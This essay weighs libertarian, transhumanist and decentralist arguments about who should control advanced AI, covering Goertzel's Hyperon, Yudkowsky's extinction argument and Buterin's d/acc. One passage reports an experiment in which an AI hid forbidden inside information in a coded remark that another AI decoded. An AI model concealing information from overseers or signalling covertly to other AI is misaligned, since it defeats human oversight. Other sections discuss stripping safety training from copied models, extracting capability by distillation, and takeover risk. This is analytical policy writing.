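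Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the conclusion that computing power makes no difference to planning. They are partly right. The claim that nobody can write down tacit knowledge has lost much of its force, because machine learning doesn't need it written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory couldn't replace, and computers now drive cars. The claim that some knowledge doesn't exist until people choose is stronger. A central AI could launch new products and watch what people bought, but that would be a market experiment without rivals willing to bet their own money that the AI was wrong.

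This argument has fairly modest implications for AI policy. Discovery needs many independent people who can try things and fail. They could do this by building on models from a few competing companies, if those companies didn't restrict what they tried. Open weights would make that freedom more secure, because nobody could withdraw the model.

In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Acemoglu (2023) asks whether a market for AI would use knowledge in a decentralised way. He observes that the technology was led by two huge corporations, Google and Microsoft, whose business was centralising information. He adds that language models may inherently require a lot of centralisation. More companies compete now, but the concern still applies. A libertarian who fears a planning board should also be uneasy about a private company that much of humanity relies on for information.

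### The Extropians and spontaneous order

Hayek described markets as a spontaneous order, one that arises from many people's separate choices without a central plan. The idea reached AI circles partly through the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who gathered around a magazine and an email list in the 1990s. In *Order Without Orderers*, their leading figure, the philosopher Max More (1991), found the same pattern in language, biological evolution and the brain, and argued that people should remake themselves by the same method. Everyone would experiment on their own body and mind, and the only restriction would be not to interfere with anyone else's path. He thought central planners would fail however powerful their computers were.

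More did not think spontaneous order was always better, since some tasks, such as writing a paper, need deliberate organisation. He also thought it depended on rules that require people to respect self-ownership and private property, and that make polluters and others pay for the costs they impose on outsiders.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later became a leading advocate of open AGI, attacked the idea on the mailing list in July 1996. He argued that an economy, like other complex systems, can settle into many different stable states, and he questioned why the one it happens to reach should be the best. He compared the market enthusiasts to Pangloss, Voltaire's philosopher who believes this is the best of all possible worlds. More (1996) replied that markets may not produce the best result but produce better ones than any other known system, and that he saw no way to tell what a good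 result was except through people's free choices. He then asked Goertzel what alternative he was proposing.

More's comparison with other systems is a reasonable claim about evidence. The remark about free choice is riskier for his side, because if free choices define what is good, nobody can ever show that a market has gone wrong. Goertzel's objection applies rather well to AI. Where training costs are enormous and early leaders can use their models to build better ones, a free market might settle on two or three dominant companies even when another stable arrangement would suit most people better.

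More himself became less committed to markets. In January 1996 the Extropians' statement of principles, *The Extropian Principles* (1996), still named "Spontaneous Order" as a core commitment, said the free market embodied it, and looked forward to a world that had evolved beyond democracy into a network of autonomous agents coordinated by trade. In October 1998, while revising the text, More (1998) told the list he no longer wanted to make markets essential. He still thought they were usually the best arrangement. But after a member proposed an economy without money, he decided that such a system, if it worked, would be perfectly compatible with Extropian aims, while "a Stalinist transhumanism" would not.

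The replacement principle was "Open Society". *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) favours free speech, experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power, and opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power". It accepts rigid hierarchies, including companies, as long as people are free to leave them. On this view, a large AI company is a problem only if its customers have nowhere else to go or if it can force people to do things. The change also makes room for publicly or commonly owned AI, provided that nobody has to take part, though a strict defender of free markets would find such ownership hard to welcome.

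### Trading with machines

In 1988, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had already proposed putting markets inside computers. They called their designs agoric systems, after the Greek word for marketplace. As More describes them, a program consists of many separate "objects". No object can alter another's internal workings, which gives each something like property rights. The objects bid for memory and disk space, paying more when demand is high. A programmer can build on other people's objects without understanding them, as a café owner can buy an oven without knowing how to make one.

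Miller and Drexler thought a similar market could help determine which parts of a neural network had contributed to a success. But developers still train networks by backpropagation, which this market was supposed to improve on. In backpropagation, one procedure adjusts every weight towards one overall target. Nobody designs the individual weights, so a model is partly a spontaneous order in More's sense, but a single company can own all of it.

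Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann later developed the idea in a book as a plan for relations between people and AI systems, and Duettmann (2024) published an updated version in *Gaming the Future*. The book argues that people want different things, that future artificial minds may want things that seem very strange to us, and that nobody is wise enough to rank all these goals. But people usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary deals tend to lead to outcomes that benefit some without harming others.

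Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, an earlier version of the chapter on AI, contrasts this with building one supreme AI and trying to give it the right values. It argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence because it combines the abilities of billions of people who don't share a goal. New AI systems should join it as participants, each too small to dominate and with an interest in keeping the rules that protect it. The model is the US Constitution, which sets officials against one another rather than depending on them to be good. In practice, whoever gives a task to an AI would inspect its workings, limit what it can do, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Secure software would have to prevent theft and sabotage, because a system that can take what it wants has no need to trade.

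A reader of the chapter objected that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans, who have little that humans want to buy. The book's answer is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 meals, while a person can write one report or make one meal. The AI gives up ten reports to make a meal, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person makes meals and sells them for five reports each. The theory shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that the person will earn enough to live on, because the land and energy that keep a person alive might be worth more to somebody running extra copies of the AI.

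The same reader pointed out that people make systematic mistakes, so a much cleverer trading partner could offer them deals that they would accept and regret. Screening out the bad deals would require knowing what is good for people, which is the problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid. Foresight Institute's book treats deception as a serious problem and describes an experiment in which an AI, forbidden to reveal inside information about Microsoft, hinted at it in a remark about clouds on the horizon. The remark puzzled human readers, but another AI understood it. Humans are fairly bad at hiding their motives, and much of our trust in one another depends on that. Foresight Institute hopes that AI assistants will negotiate on people's behalf, but these would help only if people could trust them. Voluntary cooperation is a promising rule for a world in which AI systems are roughly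 balanced and already respect property, but it does little to bring that world about.

### Code as speech and the right to compute

The rights argument doesn't depend on whether open AI has good results. If people own themselves and their computers, they may run whatever software they like, and a government that wants to stop them has to justify the restriction.

The main precedent for the libertarian argument is the fight over encryption in the 1990s. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, before dropping the case in 1996. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. It failed after researchers found a flaw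 and hardly anyone bought it.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued the government over a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the victory owed more to a change in policy than to a court ruling.

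The precedent's reach is also uncertain. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it expressly declined to say that all software is expressive. Model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read as an argument. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did. A court could easily treat a model that helps people build weapons the same way.

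Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, shifts the argument from speech to property. Under the act, any state or local restriction on owning or using hardware, software or machine learning for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Such interests include fighting fraud and harmful deepfakes. The act also requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. A state law can't bind the federal government, so the act would not have blocked the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It also doesn't give anyone a right to a company's model weights.

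### Harm to third parties

One objection to the rights argument is that running a model can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Goldfarb notes that spreading AI's capabilities also spreads dangerous tools, including help with cyberattacks and advanced weapons. Libertarians can't dismiss this objection, because their own principle forbids interfering with others, and More wanted property rights to make people pay for the costs they impose.

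Many libertarians would punish the person who misuses a model and leave the tool and its publisher alone. This is sensible for fraud or libel, where courts can find the culprit and order compensation for the victim. It fails if somebody uses a model to help start an epidemic, because no culprit could pay for the damage and most of the people owed compensation might be dead. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick recognised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and allowed a community to forbid activities that were too risky to others if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban. A libertarian could therefore accept limits on releasing a truly dangerous model. The disagreement is then about how much danger a release adds and who has to prove it.

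### Sharing control, or leaving the winner alone

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, shows that these premises can lead far from support for distributed control of AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first posted under the name Beff Jezos, helped start the movement online in 2022. He presents it as an extension of thermodynamics, in which life and civilisation grow by capturing more energy, markets and technology speed this up, and people should help this growth along. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supported the movement in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which cites Hayek's knowledge problem against central planning and says that markets prevent monopolies. In an essay earlier that year, he had argued that large AI companies should build as fast as they can, but that governments should not protect them from competition by start-ups or open-source AI.

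Both men oppose a cartel of approved laboratories and would let open models compete freely. They rely on competition between firms to limit power, and would not force any firm to share what it has built. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, by contrast, would speed up defensive and decentralising technology first. If one company pulls far ahead, e/acc has no remedy consistent with its principles. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the firm would still favour competition if one of those companies won.

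Strict libertarians have the same difficulty. Nozick held that a distribution of property is just if people acquired the property fairly and traded it freely, however unequal the result. On this view, a laboratory that bought its chips, hired its staff and sold its services to willing customers may keep its weights secret even if it comes to dominate the world economy. Forcing it to publish them or taking its shares for the public would violate property rights.

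Libertarian premises therefore support distributing control of AI most clearly where the state prevents it. They count against bans on publishing weights, licences that only rich companies can afford, and government mergers of the leading projects, as well as subsidies and exclusive contracts that favour the leading companies. Removing these barriers would let control spread if somebody wanted to spread it, but it would not reduce concentration that comes from the cost of training, which no government imposed.

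To go further, a libertarian has to accept that private power can become coercive. Hayek's dislike of monopoly suggests this view, and More comes close to stating it in his 1998 principles. A company whose AI ran the army or the courts could compel people as a state does, and any libertarian would want such a company restrained, but by then that might be impossible. The case for acting earlier therefore depends on a forecast of where market success will lead, and libertarians have usually been reluctant to let governments act on such forecasts.

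## Transhumanist premises: the case for open general intelligence

Many transhumanists expect AGI to let people outgrow their biological limits. Their case for open AGI draws on three premises:

- Advanced AI could end scarcity, disease and ageing.
- People should direct their own transformation, each in the direction they choose.
- No elite should decide for everyone else what humanity becomes.

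The hope of abundance is relevant to whether to build AGI, but hardly at all to who controls it. A secretive company that used AGI to cure ageing and sold the cure cheaply would fulfil this hope completely. Self-direction requires more, because people must be able to use AI for purposes its owner dislikes. A tolerant company could allow that, but its customers would depend on it staying tolerant. Only the distrust of elites is directly about control. Libertarians and the left share this distrust, but transhumanists have more at stake, since they think whoever controls AGI could decide what kinds of bodies and minds people may have.

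This distrust also creates a problem for transhumanists who want to build AGI themselves. Many people don't want to live alongside superhuman machines, and a group that builds one decides for them, whether or not it publishes the code. Ben Goertzel, who argued with the Extropians about markets in the 1990s and has since made one of the most detailed cases for open AGI, recognises part of the problem. He says in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that AI replacing humanity by force would be a catastrophe, but that people choosing over generations to become something else would not. He doesn't apply the same test of consent to the decision to build AGI.

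### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, asked how an open project could make its AI more likely to be "Friendly", fellow transhumanist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for the benefit of humans. They doubted that anybody could guarantee Friendliness. A proof would need big advances in mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness, though moral philosophers have never managed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, and physics has no complete theory. They also found it implausible that people could be certain how minds far more capable than their own would behave.

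Their preference for open development started from scepticism about self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They expected a larger public to find more bugs in the code and flaws in the design. They also thought secrecy offers little protection, since outsiders can seize a closed project by force, and a member who wants power or money can defect with what they know.

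Terrorists could copy the code too. Goertzel and Pitt replied that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working technology. This is a weak defence of open AGI, because an AGI would supply the skill these groups lack. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they couldn't estimate how much protection this lack of skill gave. They called their reasons for openness qualitative and accepted that there were qualitative arguments against it.

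Six of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals would work about as well in a closed laboratory. They propose that developers give the AI the capacity for ethical judgement, teach it ethics in stages, give it stable goals, and keep its early self-improvement slow and closely involved with people. They also want developers to develop ethical theory alongside the software, and to start soon, before faster computers let careless developers rush ahead. Goertzel and Pitt don't specify which proposals rely on openness, but the remaining three are the most likely to.

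One proposal is to connect AGI closely to the "global brain", here meaning humanity and its computers as a single system, so that people from many backgrounds can teach it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do much of this without publishing anything.

Another is to help people with opposed views agree on what AGI should aim for. Yudkowsky had proposed that a program work out what humanity would want if people knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Goertzel and Pitt preferred to have people work it out themselves, through long discussions between those who disagree deeply. They cited a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail. The goal is a blend of views in which everybody recognises enough of their own. These discussions would give more people a say in decisions about AI, but publishing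 source code doesn't start them, and a closed project could adopt their results.

Openness matters most to their proposal for a community of ethically similar AGIs that could correct any member that went wrong. The AGIs would need to understand one another's thinking, which is easier if their designs are public. They concede that the community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest.

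They also considered an "AGI Nanny" that would police the world and forcibly stop anyone from building highly advanced AGI until humanity understood the subject better. This idea fits badly with distrust of elites, and they left open the question of how such a system could come to power ethically. The plan would be especially difficult for an open project, because a rival team could use the same code to quickly launch a self-improving AGI.

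### Seven conditions

By 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and Goertzel returned to the question with a more structured argument, responding to Anthropic and OpenAI. As he describes their positions, Anthropic wants developers to be able to slow down together and verify that the others have done so, while OpenAI wants the US to lead and defensive uses of AI to outpace offensive ones. Goertzel thinks each company mistakes one part of the solution for the whole. He argues that seven conditions determine whether open or closed development is safer. By his deliberately low standard, AGI is safe if it never destroys humanity or does it terrible harm, even if it does not share human values.

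His own answer to all seven is Hyperon, an AI framework that he and his colleagues are building, together with ASI Chain, the blockchain it runs on. Hyperon keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a large network of linked items. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that its programs, written in a language called MeTTa, are also parts of the Atomspace and can rewrite other parts. Several kinds of AI work on this shared store. One component draws logical inferences from uncertain information, another evolves small programs by trial and selection, and a third selects the items that need attention. Neural networks work alongside them. ASI Chain is supposed to let many independent computers run one Hyperon system without a central owner.

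| Condition | Question | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computing centres that governments could find and limit? | Hyperon would run on scattered, ordinary machines, so nobody could confine it |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing and whether it has changed itself? | People could read its chains of inference, search its knowledge and inspect the programs it evolves |
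| Takeoff | Does self-improvement proceed gradually or in a sudden leap? | Nobody knows, but Hyperon's improvements should come in small steps that people can follow |
| Forkability | Can somebody take a copy and run it alone for their own ends? | Anyone could copy the code, but the copy would lose the network's shared knowledge and cooperation |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | More participants would make the network improve faster, so copies would fall behind |
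| Offence–defence | Does an early lead in AI help attackers or defenders more? | Thousands of participants could spot attacks and repair weaknesses, though engineered diseases would remain very hard to stop |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for humanity, and are they competent? | Participants would govern together, with influence weighted by reputation and constitutional limits on what they could do |

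Goertzel concedes three weaknesses. A copy much weaker than the network could still cause a catastrophe where attack is easier than defence and the harm is irreversible. He imagines a group using an AI a tenth as intelligent to design a bioweapon, then hiding in a bunker while it kills most of humanity. A determined adversary, such as a state, might also rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere. And nobody has yet shown how to stop a faction from capturing the network's government, for instance by buying votes where voting power depends on wealth.

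The seven conditions are a good checklist for comparing open with closed development because they expose what each side assumes. But Goertzel's use of the chokepoint condition is slightly odd. He argues that nobody can keep AGI closed because it will run on ordinary machines, yet he says his own project, Hyperon, will make this possible. If AGI otherwise needs huge data centres, governments can watch and limit it unless a project like his succeeds. So he is partly creating the situation he says everyone must adapt to. Somebody else might find a way to run AGI on ordinary machines anyway, but a delay of, say, ten years could make a great difference to how well prepared people were.

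Goertzel's hope for a gradual takeoff is also shaky. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes a plan for groups of AI agents to build new components from research papers, test each one and keep those that help. Humans would mostly answer questions when the agents got stuck. He expects most gains to be incremental, but he also expects that ten components will occasionally "click together" and produce a sudden jump. Being able to read the system's reasoning might help people understand such a jump afterwards, but it would not necessarily let them predict it.

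### Could somebody copy the network's intelligence?

Present-day AI offers little support for the idea that intelligence can belong to a network and be lost when the system is copied. Whoever obtains a language model's weights has nearly everything the model has learned. Goertzel agrees that ordinary open-weight models are easy to copy and strip of their safety training. He expects Hyperon to be different, but some of the advantages he lists, such as recorded reputations and a marketplace of agents, mainly help members trade and cooperate, and a group that wants a copy to design a weapon could do without them.

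Soon afterwards he proposed a stronger barrier. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, starts from the fact that a logical reasoner has a vast number of possible next steps, and the hard part is choosing well among them. Hyperon would learn this skill from experience, by reasoning clumsily, noticing what worked and using that to guide its next attempt. Skill pooled from biology, finance and many other fields should be better than skill learned in only one. Goertzel wants to protect the pooled skill, which he calls inference control, with two existing cryptographic techniques:

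- Secret sharing would break the controller into pieces and spread them over many machines, so that no single machine held a usable copy.
- Secure multiparty computation would let those machines jointly calculate the next step for a given problem without any of them seeing the whole controller.

More dangerous problems would require the cooperation of more machines and more kinds of expert. Everything else would run unencrypted, because encryption is expensive. In simplified form, let Cap(*W*) be the dangerous capability of the whole network, Fork(*W*) the most that an attacker could extract with a given budget and time, and θ the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. Goertzel wants a network in which

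Fork(*W*) < θ < Cap(*W*).

The mathematics is at an early stage, and he reports no working test. He also lists ways around the barrier. An attacker could collect enough of the network's answers to train an imitation, much as developers already distil closed models. Members with legitimate access could misuse it. Someone could create enough fake participants to fill a quorum, and one carelessly handled log file could expose the controller. The barrier would also be weak early on, before the network had accumulated much experience to protect.

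The value of θ may be the hardest problem. If, as Goertzel's example supposes, an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network could design a catastrophic bioweapon, the barrier would have to keep attackers below a tenth of the network's intelligence. Attackers could also combine whatever they extracted with the best open-weight model available.

Even if the scheme worked, Hyperon would be open only in a limited sense. People could copy and change its code, but not its most valuable skill. They would have a right to use the network and perhaps a share in governing it, which is closer to joint ownership of a closed model than to free software. Nobody could read the whole controller, even to check what it had learned, although Goertzel presents readable reasoning as one of Hyperon's main safety advantages. He would keep records for auditors and require human review of some decisions, which would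 help, but the scheme would still reduce observability to protect against copying.

Goertzel's plan for the present is much more open. He calls parallel forks "a feature rather than a nuisance", because different teams can try different designs and borrow the best parts. This is a sensible way to do research, but it also means that copies will spread while the network has the least protection.

### Would general intelligence need vast data centres?

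Goertzel thinks Hyperon could learn on large networks of ordinary computers or modest server farms. Backpropagation sends error signals back through the whole network, so the chips must exchange data constantly. Predictive coding, the method he favours, needs mostly local information, because each part of the network predicts the activity of its neighbours and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. He expects logical reasoning and program evolution to be even easier to spread over mixed hardware.

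So far there is little evidence that this will produce general intelligence. The team's current system, OmegaClaw, wraps existing language models and adds memory and logical reasoning from the Atomspace. Goertzel calls it "not yet an AGI". It may well be more useful than a language model on its own, but its fluency comes from models that others trained, generally by backpropagation in a data centre. In August 2026 his team still had no set of tests for judging whether a new component had moved the system towards general intelligence. SingularityNET, the organisation behind Hyperon, has invested $53 million in a modular supercomputer, according to Cointelegraph's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*. That is much less than the leading laboratories spend, but a supercomputer isn't ordinary hardware.

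Goertzel also argues that scaling up large neural networks is reaching its limits. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he claims that ten times as much compute now improves benchmark results only about twofold. He thinks human-level AGI could arrive by another route within 12 to 18 months, though it might easily take three or four years. The largest neural networks have kept improving rapidly since he wrote this, with results in mathematics and programming far beyond anything reported for Hyperon.

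A cheaper way to build AGI could still exist. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in principle general intelligence doesn't need a data centre. But the big companies could use a more efficient method too, especially if its inventors published it. With thousands of times more hardware, they could perhaps run more copies or build larger versions, and stay ahead. Cheap AGI would leave governments unable to confine the technology, but it might not make its users equal.

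### What SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance have built

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide decentralised infrastructure for AI, including a marketplace for AI services. In March 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with Fetch.ai, which makes software for AI agents, and the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, is now also a member.

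The partners soon fell out over money. Ocean left in October 2025. It accused the others of selling large amounts of tokens and trying to make it convert a separately managed treasury into the shared token, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*. Fetch.ai sued. Its lawyer says Ocean misled people into believing that 600 million tokens were reserved for community rewards, which Ocean disputes, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. Whoever is right, three organisations with similar aims could not agree on who controlled which assets. Goertzel's plan would need a far larger and more varied group to govern something much more valuable.

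The Alliance released a developers' version of ASI Chain and the first alpha version of Hyperon in November 2025. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the chain had reached a later test stage by spring 2026 and that its backers were aiming for a full launch late in the year. The Alliance also sells access to a language model, ASI:One, and rents out computing power.

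Its most developed product is probably Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for hosting AI agents and helping them find and pay one another. Developers had registered more than 36,000 agents there by early 2026, though a registered agent may not be in use. Dey and Viradecha, who consider it one of the most complete platforms of its kind, audited its roughly 204 documented functions and found 29 that worked fully with a standard key and 15 that needed other credentials or settings. Some of the rest were obsolete or not yet available. They also listed 62 missing capabilities. For example, developers could not search their agents' activity logs, and the platform deleted older entries. Agentverse hosts agents written in Python and is separate from Hyperon, so these gaps aren't evidence against Hyperon's design, but the Alliance's working platform lacks some of the monitoring that Goertzel's safety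 argument depends on.

In 2026 Goertzel also began to set up OpenBGI, which pairs a foundation that holds the open-source code with a company that sells products. He describes OpenAI after its move towards profit as a commercial company attached to "a nonprofit with no money and no teeth". OpenBGI has a similar structure, so its independence will depend on whether the foundation's control is irrevocable, as he promises, and whether the foundation has its own money.

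### Yudkowsky's case against many hands

Yudkowsky shares much of the transhumanist hope for advanced AI but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Goertzel about who should build it. They have argued about this since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's AI company and urged it to slow down. Goertzel later became head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The institute helped found OpenCog, the open-source project that preceded Hyperon, but Goertzel and Pitt noted that by 2012 it had come to prefer closed development.

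In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel describes Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable mind could want almost anything. On this view, few possible minds would care about people, and one that didn't could pursue a narrow goal with superhuman skill. If this is right, builders must produce one of the few minds that would care, and they may get only one attempt, since nobody could easily correct a hostile superintelligence. Each additional group able to build a superintelligence adds another chance of failure, and careful groups can't protect the world from a careless one.

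This was once a reason to leave the work to a small, careful team. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. That would stop both big companies and open projects, so it favours neither. Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky of oscillating between thinking that only he could build safe AGI and thinking that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. The two views can be reconciled, since somebody who thinks that nearly all designs are fatal might at first hope to find an exception and later give up.

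In his reply to the book, Goertzel accepts that AGI might cause human extinction but denies that this makes extinction almost certain. He argues that people will build AGI to serve at least some humans and start it off with some version of human values, rather than pick it at random from all possible minds. He also thinks that intelligence and compassion tend to grow together. He argues that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and care more for others, and that humans extend their sympathy further than other mammals. In his view, AGI is less likely to adopt one group's narrow aims if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. He fears that talk of doom will instead drive development underground or hand it to a small elite.

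His point about random minds is good because training clearly influences how AI models behave. The argument from animals is weaker. Mammals evolved to care for their young, which probably explains much of their warmth, and an AI has no such history. Goertzel's own earlier work also counts against the argument. Goertzel and Pitt warned that a human who could outwit everybody else might abandon ethics for personal wants, and they noted that others cited humanity's exploitation of less intelligent creatures as a reason for pessimism. Goertzel also concedes that a highly intelligent mind with terrible values is possible in theory. The dispute is therefore about how likely such a mind is, which neither side can reliably estimate.

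Some transhumanists close to SingularityNET put more weight on the dangers of advanced AI than Goertzel does. After attending SingularityNET's 2025 summit in Istanbul, the futurist Wood (2025) argued in *An audacious singularity analogy* that people must hear about its "real and credible dangers" if they are to reach abundance for all.

A reader of Goertzel's reply pointed out that the book's warning concerns AI built with something like current technology. Goertzel doesn't trust that technology much either. He thinks language models lack the architecture for human-level AGI, and he calls the type of neural network behind them "pretty much a black box". His confidence in open development depends on replacing these networks with a design that people can inspect. But OmegaClaw still relies on language models, and he is encouraging many teams to build on OmegaClaw.

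## Decentralist premises: defence without a central authority

Goertzel's plan relies on one large network staying ahead of anyone who breaks away from it. Decentralists claim more generally that a society is safer when its members can protect themselves without having to trust a single protector. Many of them come from cryptography and blockchain development, where engineers assume that some participants will cheat. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has produced the most developed version of the idea for AI, a programme called d/acc.

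### What is wrong with one protector

The claim combines several arguments, which hold under different conditions. The best known is that a single protector is a single point of failure. If one body guards everyone, an attacker who hacks, bribes or captures it defeats everyone's defences at once.

Adding protectors helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each protector fails 10% of the time and any one of them can stop an attack. Three independent protectors will all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. But if all three run the same software, and a flaw in it disables them 5% of the time, they will all fail at least that often, and a fourth copy would hardly help. Decentralists therefore want varied protectors as well as many of them. Ethereum's community tries to keep any one version of its software from running more than half of the network. According to Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism*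 (2023), the share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it.

A third argument is that people who can switch to another provider, or run their own copy, don't have to persuade the first provider to behave well. This freedom to leave works for software, but it doesn't protect people from dangers that everyone shares, such as an epidemic that spreads through the air.

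Finally, people close to a problem can often correct a mistake without waiting for a distant authority to admit it. Buterin's example is Covid-19, which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. A town that realised this sooner could have ventilated its schools. But towns also make mistakes, and with an infectious disease those mistakes harm their neighbours too.

### Why Buterin puts defence first

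Buterin wrote his 2023 essay a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology had done enormous good but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and "differential", which means developing some technologies ahead of others.

Buterin's main reason is political. People need a strong protector when attack is easy, and that protector may then dominate them, but they can manage with less authority when defence is easy. He contrasts the Eurasian steppes with Switzerland and with Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where mountains helped small communities stay independent. The examples are selective, and Buterin notes that local bullies can also flourish where a distant government can't reach. Email is a more relevant example, because the need to block spam has made it very hard to run an independent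 mail server, and a few large providers now dominate a system that anyone was supposed to be able to join.

Defence also reduces a community's need to decide whom to punish, which it does badly. Buterin once advised Gitcoin Grants, which lets many small donors steer a shared pool of money, and proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support. A good scam filter or a quick vaccine leaves them with fewer people to punish.

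In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained why he wants to combine decentralisation, defence and acceleration. In his view, decentralised acceleration without defence might prevent one group's dictatorship, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power as everyone's protector. Centralised defence fails if the centre is the danger. A society that gives up on acceleration loses the benefits of growth and falls behind whoever cheats. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology": systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

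### What the programme would build

Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Two are physical, one against large threats such as war and the other against small ones such as viruses. The other two concern information. Cyber defence covers cases where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, as with a stolen password, and info defence covers cases where they can't, as with a disputed news story.

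To defend against large physical threats, he favours infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, because disrupted supplies would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. He praises Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected. Starlink reduces dependence on cables and masts, but one company owns it and can switch it off.

His plans for biological defence are the most detailed. Monitors would look for new viruses in wastewater. Filters and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light inactivates germs in the air, would slow the spread indoors. Local laboratories would make vaccines from published instructions. He hopes to make a vaccine widely available within a month of the start of an outbreak. Balvi, a fund he helped to create after a cryptocurrency windfall, pays for such projects only if they are open source.

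*My response to AI 2027* (2025) estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of the paper's range of 10 to 20. It says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, but a tenfold reduction would not. The full 18-fold reduction also requires nearly everybody to have all three protections, and each to work as well alongside the others as alone.

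He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the end. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage, but if everyone had one, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. His evidence includes a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile, which is a thin basis for a forecast. The mechanism is more convincing. In May 2026 he argued that AI would make formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, one of the most important tools in security (Inabinet, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*). Developers would verify a small core and isolate the less reliable parts around it (EtherWorld, *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*). But a proof can't help if the specification is wrong, and hospitals and power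 stations will go on running old, unverified software for years.

His favourite tool for checking information is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on X if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It spreads the judging among many people, but X's owner could close it. Taiwan's Message Checker scans messages on the user's own phone for scams and rumours. He would like everyone eventually to have a local AI that is loyal to them and can warn them when a more powerful AI is manipulating them.

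Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify. Funding is also a problem, because a company can't easily charge for something it has given up control of. He says the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, so he wants new ways for communities to fund public goods.

### Where defence has kept up

Defensive measures have overcome some very serious threats. Buterin draws inspiration from the engineers who defeated cholera in the nineteenth century by cleaning up the water supply, which protected people without anyone having to identify and isolate every carrier. But city governments built many of the sewers and waterworks. Similarly, the ozone layer is able to recover because of an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Both cases support building defences early, but they give little support to doing so without a central authority.

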